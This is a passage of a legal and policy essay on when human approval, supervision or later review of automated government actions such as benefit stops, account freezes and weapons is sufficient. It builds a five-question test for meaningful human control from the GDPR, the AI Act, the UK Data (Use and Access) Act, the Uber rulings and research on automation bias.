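Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly stops a woman's payment on 1 April, and her rent is due on the 5th. If an official had to approve the stop, he could refuse, and she would lose nothing. A supervisor who notices the mistake on the 3rd can still protect her home if the agency pays her the same day. A reviewer who reads her complaint in June can give her the money back, but by then her landlord may have evicted her.

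### The loop in the weapons debate

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" have long been used in the debate about autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out three categories that were already in common use. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and fires only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself, but an operator can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. The scheme did not include review after the fact, because review cannot reverse a death.

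Human Rights Watch classed a supervised weapon as "out of the loop" if the supervision was too limited to matter. It could cite an opponent in support, the US Army lawyer Jeffrey Thurnher, who favoured such weapons but thought oversight would be ineffective if the operator rubber-stamped each attack.

In November 2012, the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does, not by how advanced the technology is. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets by itself once someone has activated it. Human Rights Watch pointed out in its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) that the directive's "autonomous" category also includes weapons with a human on the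 loop.

US policy does not prohibit weapons that choose their own targets, as Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the current directive as far as is publicly known, requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can meet this standard through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, without controlling it by hand. The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, although a defence official told the news site NOTUS in June 2026 that under it an operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). A US government paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning varies with the weapon and the situation. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems*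 (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguous wording.

The requirement for an "appropriate" level of human judgement is flexible so that the same text can cover very different weapons. But it would be a poor model for a constitutional clause, because an authority could call almost any level appropriate and a court would have little to measure it against.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in late July. The deadline was 3 September, but it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves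 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would put the phrase about appropriate human judgment into statute, but NOTUS notes that the bill does not explain what that judgment would look like.

A weapon's technical abilities do not determine which category it belongs to. The American company Anduril marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", because the drone can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack, which would put the operator "in the loop", according to Just Security. A benefits agency's software could likewise stop payments by itself or wait for approval, depending on one setting. Anyone checking whether the agency obeys the constitution therefore has to look at how it runs the software day to day.

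### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) think the image of a loop obscures more than it clarifies, so they define the human's role by what she causes. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without her contribution. They call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but she can prevent, change or override them. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch.

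The difference shows when the human does nothing. If an official must approve each decision to stop payments and is off sick, all the payments continue. If she instead has two days to veto each decision, the payments end without her having reviewed anything. Baum and Laux argue that these arrangements differ in kind, not just in how much freedom they give the machine, although a well-known scale of automation places them next to each other, at levels five and six out of ten. Their argument seems right, because when staff are absent, an approval requirement leaves the agency paying, whereas a veto period leaves the claimant without money.

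The Australian benefit cancellations expose a difficulty with the definition. Each cancellation needed an official's finding about the excuse, so the official seems to have been a gate even though she did not decide on the cancellation. Baum and Laux can reply that she was in the loop for the finding but not for the cancellation, but that reply works only if somebody has specified which process counts. A constitutional clause should therefore require human approval of the action itself, such as the cancellation, and not just human involvement somewhere in the procedure.

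Baum and Laux also claim that "human oversight" in law always means the corrective role. They define an overseer as someone prepared and able to monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. The overseer does not have to take part in every decision. A clerk who must click "approve" 800 times a day is in the loop but does not oversee the system, and a well-prepared supervisor who can stop the system may protect people better.

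This is a useful warning about clerks, but it goes too far as a description of the law. Baum and Laux concede that Article 22 of the GDPR is naturally read as requiring a human to take part in the decision. Even if Article 22 is not about oversight, Article 14 of the AI Act is, and it requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. The EU court's ruling on passenger data also requires a reviewer to check every match before it goes to the police.

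American policy also mixes the two roles. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* describes a Department of Homeland Security (DHS) directive that requires human oversight of high-impact AI and bars officials from relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or refusals of benefits.

Legal oversight can mean approving an action beforehand or supervising it as it happens. If a constitution requires only "human oversight", an authority can argue that a supervisor who can switch the system off is enough. If the drafter wants approval, the clause should state that the action has no effect until a person has approved it.

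### Approval needs enough reviewers

An approval requirement works only if the reviewers have time to consider each case. The number an authority needs follows from a simple formula:

reviewers needed = cases × minutes per case ÷ minutes available per reviewer

Suppose the benefits agency's software proposes 60,000 stops a month. A careful review takes 6 minutes, and each reviewer has 120 hours, or 7,200 minutes, a month for this work. The agency needs 60,000 × 6 ÷ 7,200 = 50 reviewers. If it employs only 5, they have 36 seconds for each case, which is barely enough to open a file and not enough to compare a bank statement with the claimant's explanation.

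The 6-minute figure must come from timing people as they review real files properly. If the agency instead divides the reviewer hours it can pay for by the number of cases, the formula will always show that it has enough staff. Even a small share of difficult cases can also raise the average substantially. If a tenth of the files take 30 minutes and the rest take 6, the average is 8.4 minutes and the agency needs 70 reviewers.

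Deadlines also affect how many reviewers the agency needs. If the software delivers all 60,000 proposals on the same day and the agency wants to decide them within five working days, each reviewer can contribute only about 30 hours, so the agency would need 200 people for that week. It could avoid this by having the software spread its proposals over the month.

An agency with 5 reviewers can properly examine 6,000 cases a month. Under an approval requirement, the other 54,000 claimants continue to receive payments until someone reviews their files. Some of them will not be entitled to the money, so the agency has a strong incentive to rush the reviews. If the reviewers can only veto decisions, those 54,000 payments stop without anyone having looked at the cases.

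An incentive to propose fewer stops would be better. A preliminary check that removed 12% of matches, as HMRC's payroll check did, would reduce the monthly total to 52,800 and the staff needed to 44.

An agency could also get around the formula by approving cases in groups. The US directive lets an operator select a "specific target group", and an official could similarly approve a list of 2,000 names with one click. But she would have decided only that the list looks plausible, without knowing anything about the people on it. Group approval makes sense only where the same undisputed fact settles every case, for example when everyone on the list has turned eighteen.

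Approval can also go out of date. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that launches a swarm of drones against a formation of enemy tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and it is unclear whether the approval still covers each tank. The same question arises if, on the 3rd, an official approves stopping a claimant's benefits from the 28th, and she sends in her missing payslips on the 15th. New evidence should cancel the approval automatically, so that someone has to reconsider the decision.

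Even 50 reviewers with 6 minutes each may approve whatever the software proposes. The formula shows only whether a real review is possible. To find out whether reviewers actually carry one out, the agency has to measure their catch rate, the share of wrongful proposed actions they stop.

### Supervision needs enough time

A supervisor can prevent a harm only if she is faster than the system:

time before the harm > time to notice + time to decide + time to stop

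Suppose the same agency pays benefits into accounts it runs, and its fraud software normally freezes about 40 of them a day. After a faulty update, the software freezes an account every 2 seconds. The supervisor needs 60 seconds to notice, 40 to decide it is a malfunction and 20 to halt the software. In those 120 seconds, the software freezes 60 accounts. The first freeze took effect after 2 seconds, so even an unusually alert supervisor could not have prevented it.

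A five-minute delay before each freeze takes effect would prevent all 60, because the supervisor halts the software about three minutes before the first freeze is due. This works only if halting the software also cancels pending freezes and the delay is longer than the supervisor's slowest plausible response. If she is away from her desk and takes ten minutes to respond, 150 freezes will already have taken effect.

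A five-minute delay also gives a thief time to empty the account. The agency could hold outgoing transfers immediately and freeze the whole account only after the delay, but one of those transfers may be somebody's rent. Whether this is acceptable depends on how quickly a person can review the case and release the transfer.

The supervisor noticed the malfunction because the number of freezes was abnormal. On an ordinary day, she would probably miss one wrongful freeze among 40, since she watches totals and does not read files. Supervision is therefore good at stopping system-wide failures but gives an individual claimant little protection. The agency should also have someone check each freeze the same day. Checking 40 freezes at 15 minutes each takes ten hours, which two reviewers can manage.

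Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, choose between the arrangements by level of risk, recommending a human in the loop for medium and high risks and a human on the loop for low ones. They consider supervision suitable for financial fraud detection because it does not slow the work down. That is reasonable if the software only alerts an investigator, but much less convincing if it freezes accounts. You also cannot tell from the level of risk whether a supervisor could act in time.

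Sometimes a system must act faster than anyone can respond. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's emergency brake. The driver cannot correct it as it acts, but people can set its sensitivity in advance and adjust it later based on experience. They call this anticipatory control and think it may remain workable for AI systems that are too fast or too numerous to watch. The London police exercised similar control when officers drew up the watchlist and authorised each use of the cameras.

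However, limits set in advance cannot reveal factual errors in a particular case. A rule that freezes accounts after three logins from abroad will freeze the account of a claimant who logs in three times while visiting her sister in Spain. Such limits should supplement rather than replace a human decision about the individual, unless the law specifies every relevant fact and nobody disputes any of them.

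### When later review is enough

Review after the fact is sufficient if the authority can fully restore anything the person loses in the meantime. Suppose a tax office's software adds a surcharge of 30 to a late return and gives the taxpayer a month to pay. If she objects, she does not have to pay until an official has decided, so the review comes after the software's decision but before she loses any money. Baum and Laux make a similar point about decisions that an authority holds back until someone has reviewed them as a batch. They think it matters more whether a person can still intervene before the decision takes effect than how much time passes.

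If the tax office collects the surcharge immediately, later review may still be enough, because most people can manage without 30 for a few weeks and the office can repay it with interest. But the review must be quick. When George Eldridge lost his disability benefits, a final decision typically took more than a year, and by then back pay could not undo whatever he had gone without.

Later review also depends on people asking for it. In Huq's housing example, 20 of the 50 people whom the tool wrongly refused never appealed. Hardly any of the pensioners who each lost 3 euros would complain either. When one mistake affects many people, the authority should correct every affected account as soon as it discovers the mistake, without waiting for requests.

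A quarterly audit can improve the software for future claimants, but it helps someone who has already lost her payment only if the agency also reopens her case.

### Matching the arrangement to the action

The table applies these conditions to six actions. For the benefit stops and the account freezes it uses the invented agency's figures.

| Action | Can the authority undo the harm? | How soon does the harm begin? | Volume | Suitable arrangement |
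| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detaining a person | No | At once | Low | Approval of each detention |
| Stopping a subsistence benefit | The lost money, but not an eviction | Within days | 60,000 proposals a month | Approval of each stop, and no more stops than reviewers can examine |
| Freezing an account over suspected fraud | Mostly, if someone acts the same day | Within hours | 40 a day, or one every 2 seconds in a malfunction | A delay, a supervisor who can halt the software, and a same-day check of each freeze |
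| Adding a small surcharge to a tax bill | Yes | When payment is due | High | Review on request, with no duty to pay until it is complete |
| Turning a voter away at the polling station | Not once the election is over | The same day | Thousands in a few hours | None, unless she can cast a provisional ballot |
| Shooting at a person | No | Instantly | Any | None |

Large systems usually need more than one arrangement. An official who approves stops one by one may not notice that the software has begun to propose twice as many for people with foreign surnames. She would also have to criticise a process she is part of. Baum and Laux therefore recommend that someone more independent look at the overall pattern.

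Urgency can also favour automation. A platform's software may reasonably cut off a live broadcast of an assault before an employee approves, because waiting would do the victim irreparable harm, while the platform can largely repair a mistaken cut by restoring the broadcast. An employee still has to review the cut within minutes, because silencing a speaker for an hour during a protest can be as effective as a ban.

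### Actions that software must not take

If an action could cause permanent harm and nobody could approve it in time or stop it before the harm occurs, an authority should look for a way to delay the action or make it reversible. If there is none, the authority should not automate the action. For example, software at a polling station might wrongly report that a voter has moved away. Officials cannot investigate while people queue, and she cannot vote after the election. But they can let her cast a provisional ballot, which stays in a sealed envelope until someone has checked her address. If the electoral law doesn't allow provisional ballots, software must not turn voters away.

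No such solution exists for a police robot that decides by itself whom to shoot. A delay would defeat the purpose, and a later review could not help. If an officer gave the order to fire, the action would no longer be autonomous. Supporters of such weapons may answer that software could be more accurate. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government has argued that automated targeting can reduce harm to civilians. This argument might justify such weapons under a rule based only on accuracy, but not under one that requires human control.

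A high volume of less dramatic actions can lead to the same result. The agency with 5 reviewers may stop up to 6,000 payments a month after a proper review, and its software must not stop any others on its own. The agency can hire more people, narrow its criteria or take longer, but it may not treat its staff shortage as proof that approval is impractical.

The DHS ban on relying solely on AI output shows how easily an ordinary policy can be waived. MeriTalk reports that a revision now lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement of the directive, including its prohibitions, if the officer documents the reasons and the exception is consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. The officer could not waive a constitutional ban on automating certain actions, because that exception would be inconsistent with law.

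## Setting the legal test for meaningful control

An official who approves a decision may control it or only sign it. A court needs a test to tell the two apart, and most legal texts on the subject rely on the word "meaningful" or a similar term.

### A phrase from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" became known through Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns to limit the harm weapons do to civilians. In April 2013, it published a paper on British policy towards fully autonomous weapons. The government had promised that people would always control its weapons. Article 36 argued that the promise meant little until the government explained what control involved, and called for meaningful human control over each individual attack.

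The paper named three elements of meaningful control. The people responsible for an attack need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. And those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens. Article 36 later added that pressing a "fire" button at a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, isn't enough. It also preferred "meaningful" to "appropriate", because "appropriate" suggests a standard that varies with the context.

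Governments have taken the opposite approach in Geneva, where they discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. A draft by a group of government experts, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. By early 2026, the draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is open to the same objection as the "appropriate levels" in the US directive. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that a few participants wanted the text to emphasise that people must always retain judgement and control.

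The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to their chair in a United Nations transcript. The report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. But Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says that states including Russia and the United States weakened the text, which no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Those terms would have helped anyone check whether control was real. An operator can hardly control a weapon whose behaviour she cannot predict, and without traceable records it is difficult to establish what she did. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey also stated that the references to control and judgement create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

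In November 2026, the treaty's review conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the conference did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, although the UN Secretary-General had wanted one by the end of that year. Constitutional drafters therefore cannot borrow an agreed definition from weapons law, and probably won't be able to before late 2028.

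### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define "meaningful human control" precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory that people are responsible for an act only if, roughly, it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own. They adapted this theory into two conditions for machines.

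The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and how it may affect the world, and to understand that others may justifiably hold her responsible for those effects.

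The Australian benefit cancellations failed both the tracking and tracing conditions. After the amendment, turning up later the same day could be a reason not to cancel someone's benefit, but the software did not take this into account, so tracking failed. Tracing failed because, it seems, nobody in the department understood how the amendment and the automation interacted.

A difficulty with tracking is deciding whose reasons are relevant. A ministry that wants to save money could say that software which cancels too many payments perfectly tracks the ministry's reasons. Under a constitutional rule, the relevant reasons must be those the law recognises, including the rights of the person affected.

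The two conditions also do not require anyone to be present when the system acts. Software that ends a payment on a child's eighteenth birthday could satisfy both if it follows the statute and a manager understands and answers for it. This makes the account useful for judging a whole system, such as the one HMRC used for Child Benefit. But a rule requiring a person to approve each action also needs a test for that person, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not really supply one.

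### Article 22 and its guidelines

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't define how much a human must contribute before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. The EU's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating" human involvement, for example if an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without any real influence on the result. Human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

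The guidelines don't bind courts, but they are the clearest official statement of what a reviewer needs. They cover authority, competence and information but don't mention time, although nobody can consider all the relevant data in a file in 36 seconds. They also leave open whether a particular official must answer for the result, because the GDPR places responsibility on the organisation that controls the data.

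In its advice to the government, the Dutch data protection authority accepted that authorities may let software select cases for closer examination without a special statute (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). They must first investigate and counter the risk of discrimination, and reassess it periodically. A person must then assess each selected case in a way that counts as meaningful. According to a Dutch senate document (Eerste Kamer, 2025), this advice applies the SCHUFA ruling to Dutch practice without weakening it.

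The authority then held a public consultation on what meaningful intervention requires, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) announced the resulting guidance. The Dutch government's page on the guidance, Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), lists its aims as thoughtful decisions and the prevention of unintended exclusion or discrimination. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) explains that the consultation draft required reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to use it when a case calls for it. The duty to use that authority is a valuable addition, because a reviewer who could reject a proposal but never does so, even when the file shows that it is wrong, leaves the claimant no better off than a reviewer without that power.

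Article 22 may change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing the individual right with a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land notes that, under this proposal, an organisation could decide by software alone even if a human could have made the decision. A constitutional clause that referred to "the meaning given in data protection law" would change in meaning along with Article 22.

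### Britain's version

The United Kingdom has already rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as her health, reliability or movements.

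The reference to profiling is sensible, because a reviewer who relies on a prediction may have little other evidence. But it doesn't help a court assess the reviewer's authority, competence or time. To decide whether the HMRC staff who suspended Child Benefit were meaningfully involved, a court would want to know whether any of them could have let a payment continue, and what evidence they would have needed to do so. The Act does not directly require a court to consider either point.

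A government minister may also make regulations that declare human involvement meaningful, or not meaningful, in particular kinds of cases. This lets the law keep up with technology, but it also lets the executive define a limit on its own conduct. If a constitution allowed the same thing, an understaffed ministry could declare a one-click approval meaningful.

The definition matters less in Britain than in the EU because the Act generally allows solely automated decisions with significant effects. People affected by these decisions must receive information about them and be able to comment on them, contest them and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion.

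### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act is concerned with systems more than with individual decisions. Article 14 obliges the provider, usually the company that develops a high-risk AI system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
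- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also keep any of the system's automatic logs under its control for at least six months in most cases.

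The division is useful because neither organisation can create control alone. If a benefits agency buys software that shows only a score, even its best caseworker cannot see why the software flagged a claimant. If the software explains its scores well but the agency forbids staff to depart from them, the explanations do not help the claimant.

The AI Act and the GDPR guidelines also differ over what a reviewer should know. Article 14 emphasises understanding the system, while the guidelines emphasise the facts of the case. A reviewer needs both. A caseworker might know that the software often mistakes loans for income, but this helps a claimant only if the caseworker can also see the loan agreement. Neither text expressly guarantees the caseworker enough time for the review, though a court could treat time as part of the "necessary support".

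The most specific rule in Article 14 concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a street camera against a police database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" is essential. Suppose each of two officers wrongly confirms one in five false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only one in 25. If the second officer sees the first one's answer and always agrees with it, the rate stays at one in five. Even separate checks may not be independent, since a close resemblance between two people can fool both officers. When the London software matched Shaun Thompson with his brother, a second comparison of the same photographs might not have helped him as much as a look at his bank card. EU or national law can exempt policing,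 migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule on the ground that it is disproportionate, and these are the areas in which someone may lose her liberty because of a false match.

These duties do not yet apply to the uses of AI listed in Annex III of the Act, which include decisions on public benefits, recruitment and most biometric identification. They were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* advises businesses to prepare now and notes that a system can count as high-risk even if a human formally makes the final decision.

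### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, the organisation behind the European Convention on Human Rights, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Article 8 obliges states to ensure "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context and the risks. It does not require a human to carry out the oversight, so a state could argue that audits by a regulator, or even monitoring by other software, are enough.

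One reply to this argument is that Article 15 requires effective procedural guarantees where an AI system significantly affects someone's human rights. The treaty's explanatory report gives human review of a decision, before or after it takes effect, as an example. But the report does not bind states as the treaty does, and its example lets them review a decision only after it takes effect. It is therefore hard to find a firm duty of human oversight in the treaty, let alone a duty of meaningful control. A court could still use the treaty to support a duty it had found elsewhere.

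The table compares the four texts by the elements of meaningful human control.

| Element | Article 22 GDPR, with its guidelines | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Council of Europe convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | To change the decision | To override the output or stop the system | Not specified | Not specified |
| Information | All relevant data | The system's limits and how to read its output | Not specified, but profiling counts | "Adequate transparency" |
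| Competence | Required | Required, with training | Not specified | Not specified |
| Time | Implied at most | Perhaps part of "necessary support" | Not specified | Not specified |
| Answerability | Lies with the organisation | Duties for provider and deployer | Lies with the organisation | States must ensure accountability for harm to human rights |

### Two employees and a symbolic act

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to apply the idea in April 2023, when it ruled on claims by drivers, mainly from Britain, against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The drivers wanted an explanation of the decisions, but the GDPR entitled them to one only if the decisions were automated.

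Uber answered that its staff had made the decisions. Members of a specialist team had looked into the cases, and two employees had to agree before an account was permanently closed. The lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not, because Uber had not shown that the human involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The drivers had also had no proper opportunity to give Uber their side.

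The case shows why the number of people involved is a poor test. Uber had two, the same number the AI Act requires for biometric matches, but it could not prove that they had influenced the decisions. The burden of proof also mattered, because the drivers could not have known what happened inside Uber's fraud team. They would probably have lost if they had needed to prove that the review had no real influence.

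The facts in the Ola case were simpler. The company's software deducted money from drivers for trips it classified as invalid, and no person took part in the decision. The court treated these deductions as automated decisions.

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic account closures. It handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case concerned the years 2018 to 2022, and the deactivations were temporary unless a driver's ratings stayed low. The authority found that Uber had breached Article 22 and had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions.

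Sterling, who saw the decision, reports Uber's response in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The signs of suspected fraud included unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Uber says that these suspensions were usually brief and that it never permanently closed such accounts without human review. It also denies automating permanent closures for low ratings, which affected 126 drivers in Europe in 2021. Uber has appealed, so a court may still reject the authority's findings.

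The fine matters more for when a human must review a decision than for how thorough the review must be. The authority that imposed it treated each temporary deactivation as a separate decision, so a human review before permanent closure could not make up for the lack of one before the suspension. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at the decisions first. The fine does not settle how thorough a review must be. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French authority that worked on the case, says the deactivations were automated because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The 2023 ruling is therefore more useful for telling a real review from an empty one.

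### Four conditions for an effective overseer

The legal texts barely address why a reviewer with the right powers may still fail to use them. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum, Biewer et al., 2024) draws on law, philosophy, psychology and computer science to identify four conditions that an overseer must meet to be effective.

The overseer must have causal power, meaning that she can change the system's behaviour or its effects. She must have epistemic access, meaning that she knows enough about the system and the situation to recognise a problem. She needs self-control to decide what to do and carry it out, which is difficult if she is exhausted, bored or distracted. She also needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to prevent the harm that oversight is meant to prevent.

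Causal power and epistemic access largely match what the GDPR guidelines and the AI Act demand, while self-control and fitting intentions add to those demands. A reviewer may have every formal power, a complete file and plenty of training, but have been looking at nearly identical cases for seven hours, or have a bonus that depends on how many payments she stops. In either case, she would pass a test that looked only at powers, files and training.

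A court would have trouble applying these two conditions directly, because it cannot know what a reviewer was thinking. But it can examine how she worked, since shift lengths, targets, bonuses and what happened to colleagues who often disagreed with the software are all matters of record. The legal test should rely on this evidence and not on her private motives.

The constitutional test also has to require someone to answer for the result, which none of the four conditions does. An anonymous reviewer could meet all four and prevent a great deal of harm, but a claimant she wronged would have nobody to ask for reasons.

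### One test with five questions

A court can combine these sources into five questions about the person who is supposed to control an action:

1. Could she reject, change or delay the action herself, without suffering for it?
2. Did she have the facts of the case, the affected person's side of the story and the grounds for the software's proposal?
3. Did she understand the law that applied and the mistakes this software tends to make?
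4. Did she have enough time to examine the case before the action took effect, at a pace she could keep up?
5. Does a record show who decided and why, and can a named official explain the decision and put it right?

The first question covers authority, and the others cover information, competence, time and answerability. The phrase "without suffering for it" covers most of what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions, and "a pace she could keep up" covers much of what they call self-control.

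The answer to all five questions must be yes. They should not be weighed against each other, as American courts weigh the factors from *Mathews*, because more of one element cannot make up for the lack of another. A minister has more authority than any caseworker, but her signature on a list of 2,000 names protects nobody if she knows nothing about the people on it. How much of each element is needed can vary with the decision. A reviewer who approves a detention needs more time and training than one who approves a surcharge of 30.

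The authority should have to prove that the answers are yes, just as Uber had to prove in 2023 that its staff had really been involved.

A reviewer can pass the second question even though the developers of a modern AI model often cannot explain why it produced a particular output. She does not have to understand how the model works, but she has to be able to check its proposal against evidence that does not come from the model. If the software flags undeclared income and identifies a deposit, she can look at the claimant's bank statement. If it produces only a number, she must be able to decide from the file alone, much as *Loomis* requires a judge to have independent reasons for a sentence. If the file doesn't allow this, she cannot approve the action.

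The fifth question carries a different danger, which is that an authority might name a junior official to answer for every decision so that she takes the blame when the system fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Each person should therefore answer for what she could control. A reviewer should answer for how she judged the file, and the head of the agency for the software, the targets and the number of staff.

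### Two reviewers at the benefits agency

The hypothetical agency's software proposes 60,000 benefit stops a month. In the understaffed version of the example, one of the 5 reviewers spent ten years as a caseworker. She knows benefits law better than anyone else in the office and has learned where the software goes wrong.

The reviewer's screen shows a name, a risk score and two buttons. Approving a stop to payments takes one click. To reject one, she has to write a justification and get her team leader's consent, and the team leader has asked why she rejects more than her colleagues. She has 36 seconds for each case, but the claimant's letter is in another system that takes a minute to open. Her name appears on the notice, but if a claimant phones to ask why the money stopped, she can only read out the score.

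She fails the test despite her competence, so in law the software has stopped these payments by itself. She lacks information and time, and using her authority has adverse consequences for her. Her name on the notice does not make anyone answerable, because neither she nor her superiors can explain the decision. Hiring another 45 reviewers would give her the six minutes she needs, but she would still see only a score and have to persuade a team leader.

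A reviewer in the properly staffed version receives a proposal to stop a man's payment because 900 arrived in his account. The agency has already written to him, and he has replied that his sister lent him the money. The reviewer's screen shows the deposit, his reply and the rule on income. She knows from her training that the software cannot distinguish a loan from wages. She finds the sister's name on the bank statement and a signed agreement with the same date and amount, and rejects the proposal. The review takes five minutes and she needs nobody's consent. She records her reason in two sentences, so that a colleague could explain it if an auditor asked.

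She would also have passed the test if she had approved the stop after looking at the same evidence and recording why she did not believe him. She might have been wrong, and he could have appealed, but she would have made the decision. The next file contains no reply from the claimant, and the software's explanation mentions a foreign bank account whose records she cannot see. She puts the stop on hold and asks for the statement. If her agency did not let her do that, she would fail the test for this file, even though she passed it for the previous one.

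## Measuring whether reviewers stop wrongful actions

A reviewer can have all the authority, information, training and time that the legal test requires and still approve most of the wrongful actions she sees. The test establishes that she was in a position to control the action. How often people in that position stop mistakes is an empirical question, and many experiments have found that they are bad at it.

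Green collected 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasise the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". These policies all rely on people being able to tell when an algorithm is wrong. Green reviewed the research available in 2021 and concluded that people cannot do this reliably. American judges, for example, often detain defendants whom software recommends releasing before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green thinks oversight policies can therefore do harm by making flawed software seem safe enough to use.

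### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead a reviewer at the benefits agency to stop a man's payment even when his sister's loan agreement is open on the reviewer's screen. It can also make people miss a problem because the system did not warn them.

Much of the evidence comes from medicine. In a 2023 study, 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, with and without help from AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) reports that the researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors made with AI help to automation bias. This is a share of the errors, not of all the diagnoses, so it doesn't show whether AI help reduced errors overall. Suppose the clinicians had made 100 errors alone and 44 with AI, 20 of them from automation bias. The share would still be 45.5%, even though the AI would have prevented more than half of the errors.

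The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes two similar studies. In the first, from 2023, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, however experienced they were. In the second, from 2021, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. They made worse choices when software gave them a wrong recommendation with an easily understood explanation.

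Police officers made the same mistake in the field, during an early London trial of live facial recognition. They judged the software's matches to be correct three times as often as they were, according to a 2020 study that Green cites.

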